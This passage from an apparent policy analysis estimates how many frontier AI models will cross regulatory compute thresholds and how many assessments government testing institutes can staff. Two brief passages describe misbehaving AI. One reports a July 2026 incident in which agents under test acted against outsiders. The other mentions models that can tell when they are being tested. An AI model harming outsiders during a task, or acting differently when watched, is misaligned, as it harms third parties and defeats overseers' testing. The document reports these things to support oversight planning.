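How much this limits an institute depends on how much of the work needs experts. In the invented example of an assessment that takes 18 person-weeks, suppose software could do 6 of them and the other 12 need experts. If automation removed all 6, a team of six people could test 24 models a year instead of 16, provided that all six had the expert skills. If harder safeguards, longer transcripts and checks on whether models can tell they are being tested then raised the expert work by half, the team would be back to 16 models a year, with experts spending 18 person-weeks on each instead of 12.

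## How many models are trained above the regulatory thresholds each year

How large a testing institute needs to be depends on how many models it has to test. Legislators who use compute thresholds have mostly chosen 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the number of models above each threshold is growing every year.

### What the existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act uses the lower threshold. Under its *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with "systemic risk". The European Commission can also put other models in this class if their abilities or effects are equivalent. The Commission says the aim was to capture models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time, which only a handful of companies were developing.

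The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the class. Article 55 of the Act then requires the company to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to run its own evaluation, but the company does not have to wait for one before release.

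California's SB 53, from September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. This counts later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They have to write safety frameworks and report safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. Its backers dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

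New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. None of these laws makes a release wait for a government test, so companies can release their models even if an institute falls behind on testing.

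### What the bills of late 2026 would change

Several bills in Congress would go further, though none has become law. The first drafts threatened the state thresholds. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which uses a cyber benchmark instead of a compute threshold.

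Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer above that threshold would have had to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it was deployed. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to hire a government-licensed private verifier.

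The verifier would have assessed the company's safety practices continuously, so its workload would have depended more on the number of companies than on the number of models. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended the model.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By December, the leading proposals no longer included the override. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous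 models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on private verifiers to do the testing and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but that bill would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would therefore have to review test results, which takes much less work than producing them, although a slow review could still delay a release.

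The SAFE AI Act is the proposal that would put most of the work on the government. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed quickly, the evaluators would not start work until mid-2028.

Hashim and colleagues do not give a compute threshold for any of the three bills. If Congress chose 10^26, as the July FRONTIER Act did, the forecasts for that threshold would be a reasonable guide to how many models the law would cover.

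### Kumar and Manning's forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast is fitted to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, drawn from a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. A model is notable if it meets at least one of five criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or more than a million users a month.

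Kumar and Manning began with all the computing that AI would use, for training and everything else. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, but Dean forecast in 2024 that AI computing would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, so their median growth rate was (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1-fold a year. They acknowledged that the weighting was subjective.

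Next they assumed that 40% of the computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Companies would use the rest for other work, such as running models for customers and carrying out experiments.

The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest model of each year would usually account for between 5% and 50% of it. They considered the lower shares more likely because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale. For the smaller models, they extended a pattern from past years, in which models ten times as large used about ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90% of the training compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size accounted for 8.6%.

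They then filled each band with models of random size until the models had used up the band's share of the compute, and counted the models above each threshold. They ran the whole simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median totals and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the simulations.

| Year | Total above 10^25 at year's end | Added in the year | Total above 10^26 at year's end | Added in the year |
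|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | | 0 (0–0) | |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 7 (3–11) | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 24 (12–38) | 17 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 47 (27–81) | 23 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 81 (45–148) | 34 |

For a testing institute, the yearly additions matter more than the totals because it tests models when they are new. The additions in the table are approximate because they are differences between yearly medians, and the simulation with the median total in one year may not have the median total in the next. Subtracting the ends of the ranges is even rougher, but it gives some idea of the spread. For 2026, the result is 19 to 55 new models above 10^25 and 9 to 27 above 10^26.

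The additions grow by roughly the same amount each year because of the forecast's assumptions. If one band has ten times the total compute of the band below, and each of its models uses ten times as much, both bands contain the same number of models, about 15 a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast. When training compute grows 4.1-fold, the largest model moves up by about 0.6 of a band, so the range between a fixed threshold and the largest model widens by the same amount. Each year's additions therefore exceed the previous year's by about 0.6 × 15 = 9 models, close to the increases of 6 to 11 in the table.

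Raising the threshold tenfold would give a regulator about two more years before a similar number of models exceeded it. The median total above 10^25 was 23 at the end of 2024. The forecast is for 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This is a weak test, since they had used data from the same years to build the forecast. Their ranges also don't account for a known gap in the database, which misses many models that are not notable. This gap biases the medians downwards, especially for thresholds far below the largest models, so by 2028 it will affect the 10^25 forecast much more than the 10^26 one.

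### Epoch AI's forecast

A month later, Epoch AI published its own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which starts from the largest training run rather than the world's total computing. Epoch AI projected how much the developer of that run would spend on hardware, how much computing the money would buy and how long the run would last. It then estimated the number of notable models each year and distributed them across smaller training runs according to the historical pattern.

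In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows 18% a year. This gives about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. At the conservative extreme, investment levels off and only a few models a year come close to the largest, so the total is about 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030. At the aggressive extreme, AI is so profitable that many more developers train very large models, and the totals are about 80 and 528.

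The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, at 24 and about 30 models. Their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because both extend trends from the same database and would miss any model it omits. They also seem to diverge later. If the number of models added each year in Kumar and Manning's forecast kept rising by nine, about 43 would be added in 2029, for a total of 124, roughly half of Epoch AI's 235. An institute can use either forecast to plan for 2027, but it faces a much wider range when planning for 2030.

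### Checking the forecasts against the count

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that have probably passed the lower threshold. The latest version has 33 publicly disclosed models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, the newest from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 34 by then, assuming an even pace through the year. This match is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate, because they wrote in April 2025, when the count was already about 30. The list ends too early to test the figures for 2026.

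It is even less useful for the higher threshold. Only two of the models have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Another eight models, including o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, and some of them may also be above the threshold.

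The count has also gone down. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited an Epoch AI estimate of two models above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 came out the following month, so it was not one of them, and Epoch AI must have since lowered its estimate for at least one of those two. The most likely one is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI now puts at 6.4 × 10^25.

Such revisions are common because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and none of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

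Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but might not be. If all 22 were above that threshold, and so were the 33 already counted, the mid-2025 total would be 55. Regulators face less of this uncertainty than outsiders because the AI Act requires companies to tell the Commission when their models cross the threshold.

### Training runs, releases and tests

Even an exact count of models above a threshold would not show how many tests an institute has to run. In its forecast, Epoch AI counts all versions built on the same training run as one model. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because the Chinese company made R1, which reasons at length before answering, by training V3 further.

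That is sensible for a forecast, since minor versions are hard to track, but further training can add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards. A tester could not assume that results for V3 still held for R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a single entry on Epoch AI's list, yet the UK institute tested both the original and the October 2024 upgrade before each was released.

If every training run led to one major upgrade that also needed a test, the 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 would mean 34 tests. The true ratio of tests to training runs is unknown and would depend on how a law treated modified models. The July FRONTIER Act would have given regulators 180 days to define a substantial modification. Depending on the definition, most upgrades could have been exempt from reporting, or the number of reports could have doubled. Epoch AI expected that, under the AI Act, a new version would count separately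 only if it significantly changed the risk.

Epoch AI can count a model only once the public knows about it, so its counts leave out models that companies keep for their own use. This gap is fairly small for now, because the existing voluntary tests mostly cover models headed for release. It would matter a great deal under the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would test models before internal use. A company might train several versions, use them all in its own research and release only the best.

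Other differences would reduce the work. Three of the 33 models on the list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether such models count as general-purpose under the AI Act. They also noted that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model available only elsewhere, such as in China. At least four models on the list are Chinese. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which is marked as still in training.

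The thresholds also do not pick out the models that governments have most wanted to test. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the Californian threshold. The estimate is based on benchmark scores and could be far off, but it fits the training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic's chief executive has described. A law that required tests only above 10^26 FLOP would probably have exempted this model, which was the first that the British and American institutes tested in parallel. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether such a law would have exempted o1, because Epoch AI has no compute figure for it.

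### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Since the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing, a regulator could tie the threshold to the largest model so far. In an example from Kumar and Manning, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months, and the rule covers any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute.

On this definition, the median forecast hardly changes: 14 models in 2025, 15 in 2026, 16 in 2027 and 15 in 2028. The 90% range is wide, from 6 to 29 in 2026 and from 7 to 35 in 2028. The median is 6 to 8 models a year if the rule covers only models with at least about a third of the largest model's compute, and 20 to 24 if it goes down to about a thirtieth.

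Past counts varied more from year to year than these medians suggest. The database lists 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. Kumar and Manning's method gives medians of 12, 9, 9 and 9 for those years, so it was too high for 2020 and too low for the next three years. Epoch AI, which makes a similar count, expects 11 such models in 2030, with 3 and 56 in its extreme scenarios.

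The number of models to test each year also stays steady only if the largest models keep growing. They didn't grow in 2024, when GPT-4o, the largest model in the database for that year, used less compute than Gemini Ultra had in 2023. Other companies caught up, and Kumar and Manning's median for 2024 is 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice as many as for any later year. If growth stalled again, an institute staffed to test 15 models a year might have to test 30.

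A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute, would have covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest model on Epoch AI's list in October 2024 was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. But a single very large training run can raise the threshold above the compute used for a rival's best model. After xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out the same month with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 and would not have been covered if the threshold had been updated immediately.

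Kumar and Manning make a more basic objection, that a model's danger may depend on its training compute rather than on how far it is behind the largest model. A model that can help someone build a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it no longer counts as large and many more developers can train one like it. A moving threshold would exempt those later models from testing. This matters less if the institute has already tested a similar model and society has adapted to what such models can do, but a new developer may have much weaker safeguards.

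Ranking models would also keep the number steady. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Companies would find it hard to plan around a law using this definition, because a developer could not know its rank without knowing what its competitors were training in secret. The factor-of-ten rule has a milder form of the same problem, since the regulator only has to find out the size of one model.

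The existing laws set fixed thresholds but allow some adjustment. The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold. California legislators dropped a clause from the final bill that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, and the state's Department of Technology instead reviews the law each year. The July FRONTIER Act would have let a new Commerce official raise the compute threshold by rule but not lower it, so Congress would have had to pass another law to cover smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous.

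## What one assessment costs, and how many a year the institutes could do

Neither institute has published how many person-weeks an assessment takes, so comparing these model counts with the institutes' capacity requires an estimate. A top-down estimate divides a year's testing work by the number of models tested, while a bottom-up estimate adds up the people and weeks that a single assessment needs. Both involve guesses. In the tables, "sourced" means that a published figure exists and "assumed" means that it doesn't.

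### Dividing a year's work by the models tested

The top-down estimate is:

person-weeks per model = technical staff × share of their time on testing × working weeks ÷ models tested

The UK institute's first year, to November 2024, is the best to use because it is the only year with a firm count of models (16). The technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. It may have grown to 50 by the autumn, but that is a guess.

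Recent job adverts help with the other inputs. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* offers at least 25 days of leave, eight public holidays and five days for learning, which leaves just under 45 working weeks a year. According to the advert, the same people might build tests, run them before a model's release, look into odd behaviour and answer research questions, but it doesn't give the share of time for each. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Red Team* describes a similar mix of work. NIST's list of new posts for the US centre doesn't give a clear share either, since anything from a fifth to three-quarters of the people on it could count as testers.

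| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 25 | 30 | 50 | Middle sourced, others assumed |
| Share of time on testing and building tests | 25% | 50% | 75% | Assumed |
| Working weeks | 45 | 45 | 45 | Sourced, from 2026 leave terms |
| Models tested | 16 | 16 | 16 | Sourced |
| Person-weeks per model | 18 | 42 | 105 | |

The middle figure depends heavily on the staff count. With 50 people at half time, it would be 70.

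The estimate is higher for the next 13 months, when the institute tested at least 15 more models while growing towards its present technical staff of more than 100. If it averaged 65 people and they still spent half their time on testing, each model took up to 106 person-weeks. But testing may have taken a smaller share of their time, since the AI Security Institute's blog has many posts from 2025 on controlling AI systems and other research. If the share was a quarter, each model took up to 53 person-weeks.

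If the US centre has 17 to 33 staff, with the same wide range for the share who are testers, and does 18 to 24 evaluations a year, each evaluation takes 7 to 61 person-weeks. NIST probably counts smaller pieces of work as evaluations, and the estimate leaves out evaluators from other agencies.

### Adding up the people and weeks

The bottom-up estimate is the number of domain teams times the people per team times the weeks they work. The joint tests covered four domains for Sonnet and three for o1. The only observation of team size comes from The New York Times, which watched four experts try to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

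The number of weeks is harder to determine because the institutes don't publish how long they have access to each model. miclchen found some of these periods in Anthropic's system cards. The UK institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025 and had less than a week to evaluate it. The institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. The US centre had a week with each of the two Opus models.

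Much of the work happens outside these windows. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the report of the results, before connecting to a new model. It compared this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before seeing the data. The middle case therefore allows three weeks, with one to prepare, one to test the model and one to check and report the results.

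| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain teams | 3 | 4 | 5 | Low and middle sourced, high assumed |
| People in each team | 2 | 4 | 5 | Middle from one sourced example, others assumed |
| Weeks | 2 | 3 | 6 | Assumed, guided by sourced windows and test tiers |
| Person-weeks per assessment | 12 | 48 | 150 | |

The test of Opus 4.6 probably took less work than the middle case. Sixteen people working for three days put in about 10 person-weeks, and doing the middle case's 48 person-weeks in three days would take 80 people. The institute could presumably reuse plans and tools from its test of Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier.

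Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Twenty business days of testing by the same 16 people would take 64 person-weeks. Every government testing window in Anthropic's system cards was shorter than 10 business days.

The high case covers an elevated test with full red teaming, but it leaves out the volunteers in a human uplift study and perhaps some retesting. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. Checking each fix could easily take one person two days, or about five person-weeks for a dozen fixes.

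### Why the two estimates differ

The middle estimates, 42 and 48 person-weeks, measure different things, so their closeness offers little reassurance. The top-down figure includes the work of building tests, which raises it, and averages a few full assessments with a larger number of light tests, which lowers it. The bottom-up figure is for one full assessment with the tests already built.

A hypothetical split of the first-year total shows the effect. Thirty people at half time for 45 weeks make 675 person-weeks. If they spent half of that on building tests, about 338 person-weeks would remain for assessing models. If 12 of the 16 models got a light test from three people over two weeks, at 6 person-weeks each, those tests would have taken 72 person-weeks. That would leave about 266 for the other four models, or about 66 each. A full assessment would then have taken about 50% more staff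 time than the average suggests.

The most useful figure for judging capacity is the staff time for a full assessment plus its share of test building. In the middle case, the assessment takes 48 person-weeks and its share of test building is 338 ÷ 16 = 21, for a total of about 70. The same calculation gives about 20 person-weeks in the low case and 200 in the high case. The institute's share of building work could be larger now, because tests become too easy for new models so quickly.

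An assessment that takes 70 person-weeks costs about £200,000 in pay and pensions, which is modest. The red team advert lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of basic pay. Someone in the middle of the scale therefore costs about £128,000 a year, or £2,800 per working week. Using the bottom and top of the scale gives £120,000 and £260,000 per assessment. Computing, offices and payroll taxes are extra. For the US centre, the Institute for Progress and NIST figures of $454,000 and $642,000 per employee imply $0.7 million to $1 million per assessment, but those figures include computing, contracts or equipment.

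### Assessments a year and new models a year

The UK institute doesn't say how many of its technical staff test models. If the equivalent of 40 people work full-time on testing and building tests, they have 40 × 45 = 1,800 person-weeks a year. That is enough for about 26 full assessments at 70 person-weeks each. In the low and high cases, it is enough for 90 and 9 assessments.

The US centre has far less capacity. If half of its roughly 25 staff work on testing, they have about 540 person-weeks a year, enough for about eight full assessments. Help from other agencies would raise that number. NIST planned to publish four reports a year with the centre's existing funding, which is the same order of magnitude as this estimate.

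Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that companies will release 17 models above 10^26 FLOP and 32 above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The UK institute could therefore test every model above 10^26 FLOP once, but not every model above 10^25. The table shows how many full-time evaluators it would take to test the models above each threshold, at 70 person-weeks per test, if each training run leads to one, two or three versions that need testing.

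| Year and threshold | New models | One version each | Two versions | Three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, 10^26 FLOP | 17 | 26 | 53 | 79 |
| 2026, 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 50 | 100 | 149 |
| 2028, 10^26 FLOP | 34 | 53 | 106 | 159 |
| 2028, 10^25 FLOP | 48 | 75 | 149 | 224 |

If each model has two versions, 40 evaluators couldn't assess all the models above even the higher threshold in 2026. These figures are somewhat too high, because a second version shouldn't need many new tests. But Kumar and Manning point out that a law might also cover companies that modify someone else's model, and their counts exclude those companies.

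Uncertainty about the effort per assessment matters more than uncertainty about the number of models. The effort ranges from 20 to 200 person-weeks, a factor of ten, while the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 ranges from roughly 9 to 27, a factor of three. If the institutes published their staff hours for even a handful of tests, the estimate would improve far more than it would with a better forecast of training runs.

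### When several models arrive at once

Annual totals hide how unevenly the work arrives. Suppose 17 models a year come in at random times and each spends four weeks in testing, the European code's minimum. On average, 17 × 4 ÷ 52 = 1.3 models are in testing at once. If every test starts as soon as its model arrives, the chance of finding exactly k models in testing follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for independent random events:

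P(k) = e^(−1.3) × 1.3^k ÷ k!

About 14% of the time, three or more models are in testing at once, and 27% of the time there are none. Testing three at once takes 48 people, at 16 evaluators per model, which is more than the 40 assumed for the UK institute.

At 32 models a year, an average of 2.5 are in testing at once. Three or more are in testing about 45% of the time, and five or more about 10% of the time. Testing two versions of each of the 17 models above 10^26 FLOP would give almost the same result, since that makes 34 tests.

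Suppose the institute has a fixed number of 16-person teams, takes models in the order they arrive, and makes them wait when every team is busy. Because people take leave, the institute needs 18 or 19 staff to keep 16 at work all year, so 40 evaluators would be just enough for two teams. The table uses standard queueing formulas and assumes every test takes exactly four weeks.

| Models a year | Teams | Share of time teams are busy | Average wait |
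|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 65% | About 11 days |
| 17 | 3 | 44% | About 2 days |
| 32 | 3 | 82% | About 18 days |
| 32 | 4 | 62% | About 3 days |

Two teams could test 26 models a year, about 50% more than the 17 that arrive, but the average wait would still be a week and a half. If some tests ran much longer than others, waits could be roughly twice as long. If 32 models arrived each year, the two teams' backlog would grow by about six models a year.

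Real releases come in clusters. The UK institute published findings on Claude Mythos in April 2026 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at most four weeks later. Another tester, SecureBio, was working on early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. If the institute's two assessments each took four weeks from start to finish, they almost certainly overlapped. In July the institute reported on or tested at least five models: Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies also watch each other's launches, so releases may cluster more than they would by chance.

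Moving people between tests is harder than it looks from the arithmetic. A biologist can't fill a gap in the cyber team, and even another cyber expert may first need permission to see the model. To protect confidentiality, the AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups with different access, each with a list of named people, and uses code names for companies and individual tests.

Interruptions also reduce the number of assessments an institute can do. One that can do 26 a year loses one for every two weeks it stops testing. When the institute discovered in July 2026 that agents had acted against outsiders, it ended the tests it was running and quarantined the affected environments, and later that day disabled everyone's access to the models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is unclear how long the stoppage lasted.

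While testing remains voluntary, developers don't delay releases to wait for the institute, so it does a shorter test or none. This may be easy to miss, because the institute still counts the model as tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, was unusually open about this with Opus 4.6. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a long time, and declined to give a formal assessment.

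### Hiring more evaluators

If an assessment takes 70 person-weeks, doing one more a year requires about 1.6 more evaluators. The increase NIST has requested for the US centre would pay for 25 full-time equivalents. If about three-quarters of them worked on testing, as a generous reading of the job titles suggests, they could do another 12 assessments a year, which would more than double the estimated eight.

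Representative Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would also authorise its funding, Roll Call reported, but Congress would still have to approve the spending separately. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News.

Both institutes would still have to recruit the staff. New hires at the UK institute must pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting before they start. The institute strongly prefers people who are also eligible for counter-terrorism clearance, and some jobs require more. Few people understand both language models and a field such as virology, and these conditions reduce the number further. AI companies also pay such people far more than the institutes do. Once new staff are hired, experts have to spend time training them.

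An institute that hires enough people for its busiest periods will have spare staff at other times. With three teams for 17 models a year, each team is free for more than half the year. The evaluators can use that time to build the next set of tests, but a finance ministry may see only that the institute could do 39 assessments a year and does 17.

### Testing some models less thoroughly

The UK institute's tier scheme would cut the work per model instead of adding people. Fully assessing all 32 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take 32 × 48 = 1,536 person-weeks, not counting the work of building tests. Light tests of all 32 at 6 person-weeks each would take 192 person-weeks. If 10 of the models then needed a full assessment, that would add 480, for a total of 672 person-weeks, less than half the work of fully assessing all 32.

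The saving depends on most models staying in the light tier, but frontier models improve so fast that many would move up to a full assessment. If 28 of the 32 moved up, the scheme would save nothing, because the light tests would take as much work as the four full assessments they avoided.

A light test could also miss a dangerous model. If 10 models a year deserve a closer look and the light test misses one in ten, one dangerous model a year would get only the light test. That may still be better than leaving some models untested because there are too few evaluators. Doing fewer full assessments would also give staff more time for each one.

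Fully assessing only one version in each model family (all the versions built on the same training run) would save a similar amount. With two versions of each of the 17 models above 10^26 FLOP, full assessments of every version would take 1,632 person-weeks. Giving the second version a light test instead would reduce this to 918. But the institute recommended in its 2024 post that models be tested again after a company fine-tunes them for a particular field, connects them to new tools or lets them handle longer inputs, and companies often make such changes.

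The institute has also considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the one the company will release. This would barely change the number of person-weeks, but it could move some of them away from the weeks before a launch, which would help when launches cluster together. The institute said that defining "similar enough" was still an open scientific question. Even a single pre-release test can involve more than one version, as when SecureBio assessed two versions of GPT-5.5 in its eight days.

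Raising the compute threshold makes the biggest immediate difference. Moving it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP removes 15 models from the 2026 total, saving the work of about 23 evaluators. But the reduction would last only about two years, because the number of new models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest model's compute, would keep the need at about 23 evaluators as long as the forecast of roughly 15 models a year held.

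Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could cover fewer models, or increase their capacity while setting lighter requirements for less risky models. But if governments cover fewer models, dangerous abilities soon spread to the exempt ones. In July 2026 the UK institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

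### Sending work to outside assessors

Government institutes could have private or semi-public bodies test some domains. If outsiders tested two of the four domains and the institute spent 4 person-weeks checking their work, the institute's staff time per assessment would fall from 48 person-weeks to 28. Including each assessment's share of the time spent building tests, it would fall from about 70 to 49. The UK institute's 40 evaluators could then assess about 37 models a year instead of 26.

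Outsiders can also build the tests. If companies such as Scale, which made the DualChem chemistry benchmark FedScoop described, did half of that work, the institute would spend 59 person-weeks on each assessment instead of about 70, and could do about 30 a year. The total work wouldn't shrink in either case, and the outsiders would often hire from the same small pool of experts as the government.

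Outside evaluators also have little capacity to spare. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a METR report on GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June 2026 and the next, on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. That 88-day gap implies about four reports a year, though METR was also doing a long risk assessment for part of that time. As CEPA notes, METR and Apollo each concentrate on particular risks, so neither could replace a whole institute.

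Deciding who would choose and pay the assessors is harder. AI companies now produce the evidence for their own safety claims or pick the vendors who do, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation proposes a clearing house, which would need its own staff, to accredit and fund assessors so that they don't depend on the companies they assess.

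Some of the work also requires information that isn't public. The US cyber benchmark is classified, and CBS News reported in September that the wider testing framework was still unpublished, so most outsiders can't know what the government is looking for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Department of Defense could appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from relying on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

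The federation concedes that putting another body between the developer and the agencies would take time and resources. It considers this manageable but does not estimate the delay. In a 30-day review, even a week spent passing the model and the results back and forth would use up almost a quarter of the time.

Developers may also need time. METR (2026) considers it reasonable for companies to review an outsider's report before publication to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal their secrets. A government institute with a secure channel to the company could give officials its findings first and settle the wording of a public report later.

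### Accepting each other's results

If the two institutes each gave the 17 models above 10^26 FLOP a full assessment, they would spend a combined 1,632 person-weeks, again not counting the time to build tests. If each instead assessed half the models and spent 4 person-weeks checking each of the other's reports, the total would fall by 46%, to 884. The US centre can do an estimated eight full assessments a year, roughly enough for its half.

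More institutes could join in the testing. Nine countries and the European Union founded the international network of institutes in 2024, and according to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own. Joint testing would also benefit companies, because they could avoid a series of overlapping tests with different standards.

But governments want to test models partly because their institutes can draw on intelligence about real attackers and weapons programmes that outsiders don't have. An institute may be unable to share that intelligence even with a friendly country, so a government that accepts another's result may have to take the most sensitive part on trust. The UK institute published none of its biology findings from the 2024 joint tests. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". Yet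 the institute lost early access to some models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 at the White House's request. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

Sharing the work would also remove the kind of cross-check that exposed the scoring error in the Llama 3.1 pilot. Repeating one domain in four would keep some of that protection. This would add 12 person-weeks for each of the 17 models and bring the total to 1,088 person-weeks, a third less than two full sets of assessments.
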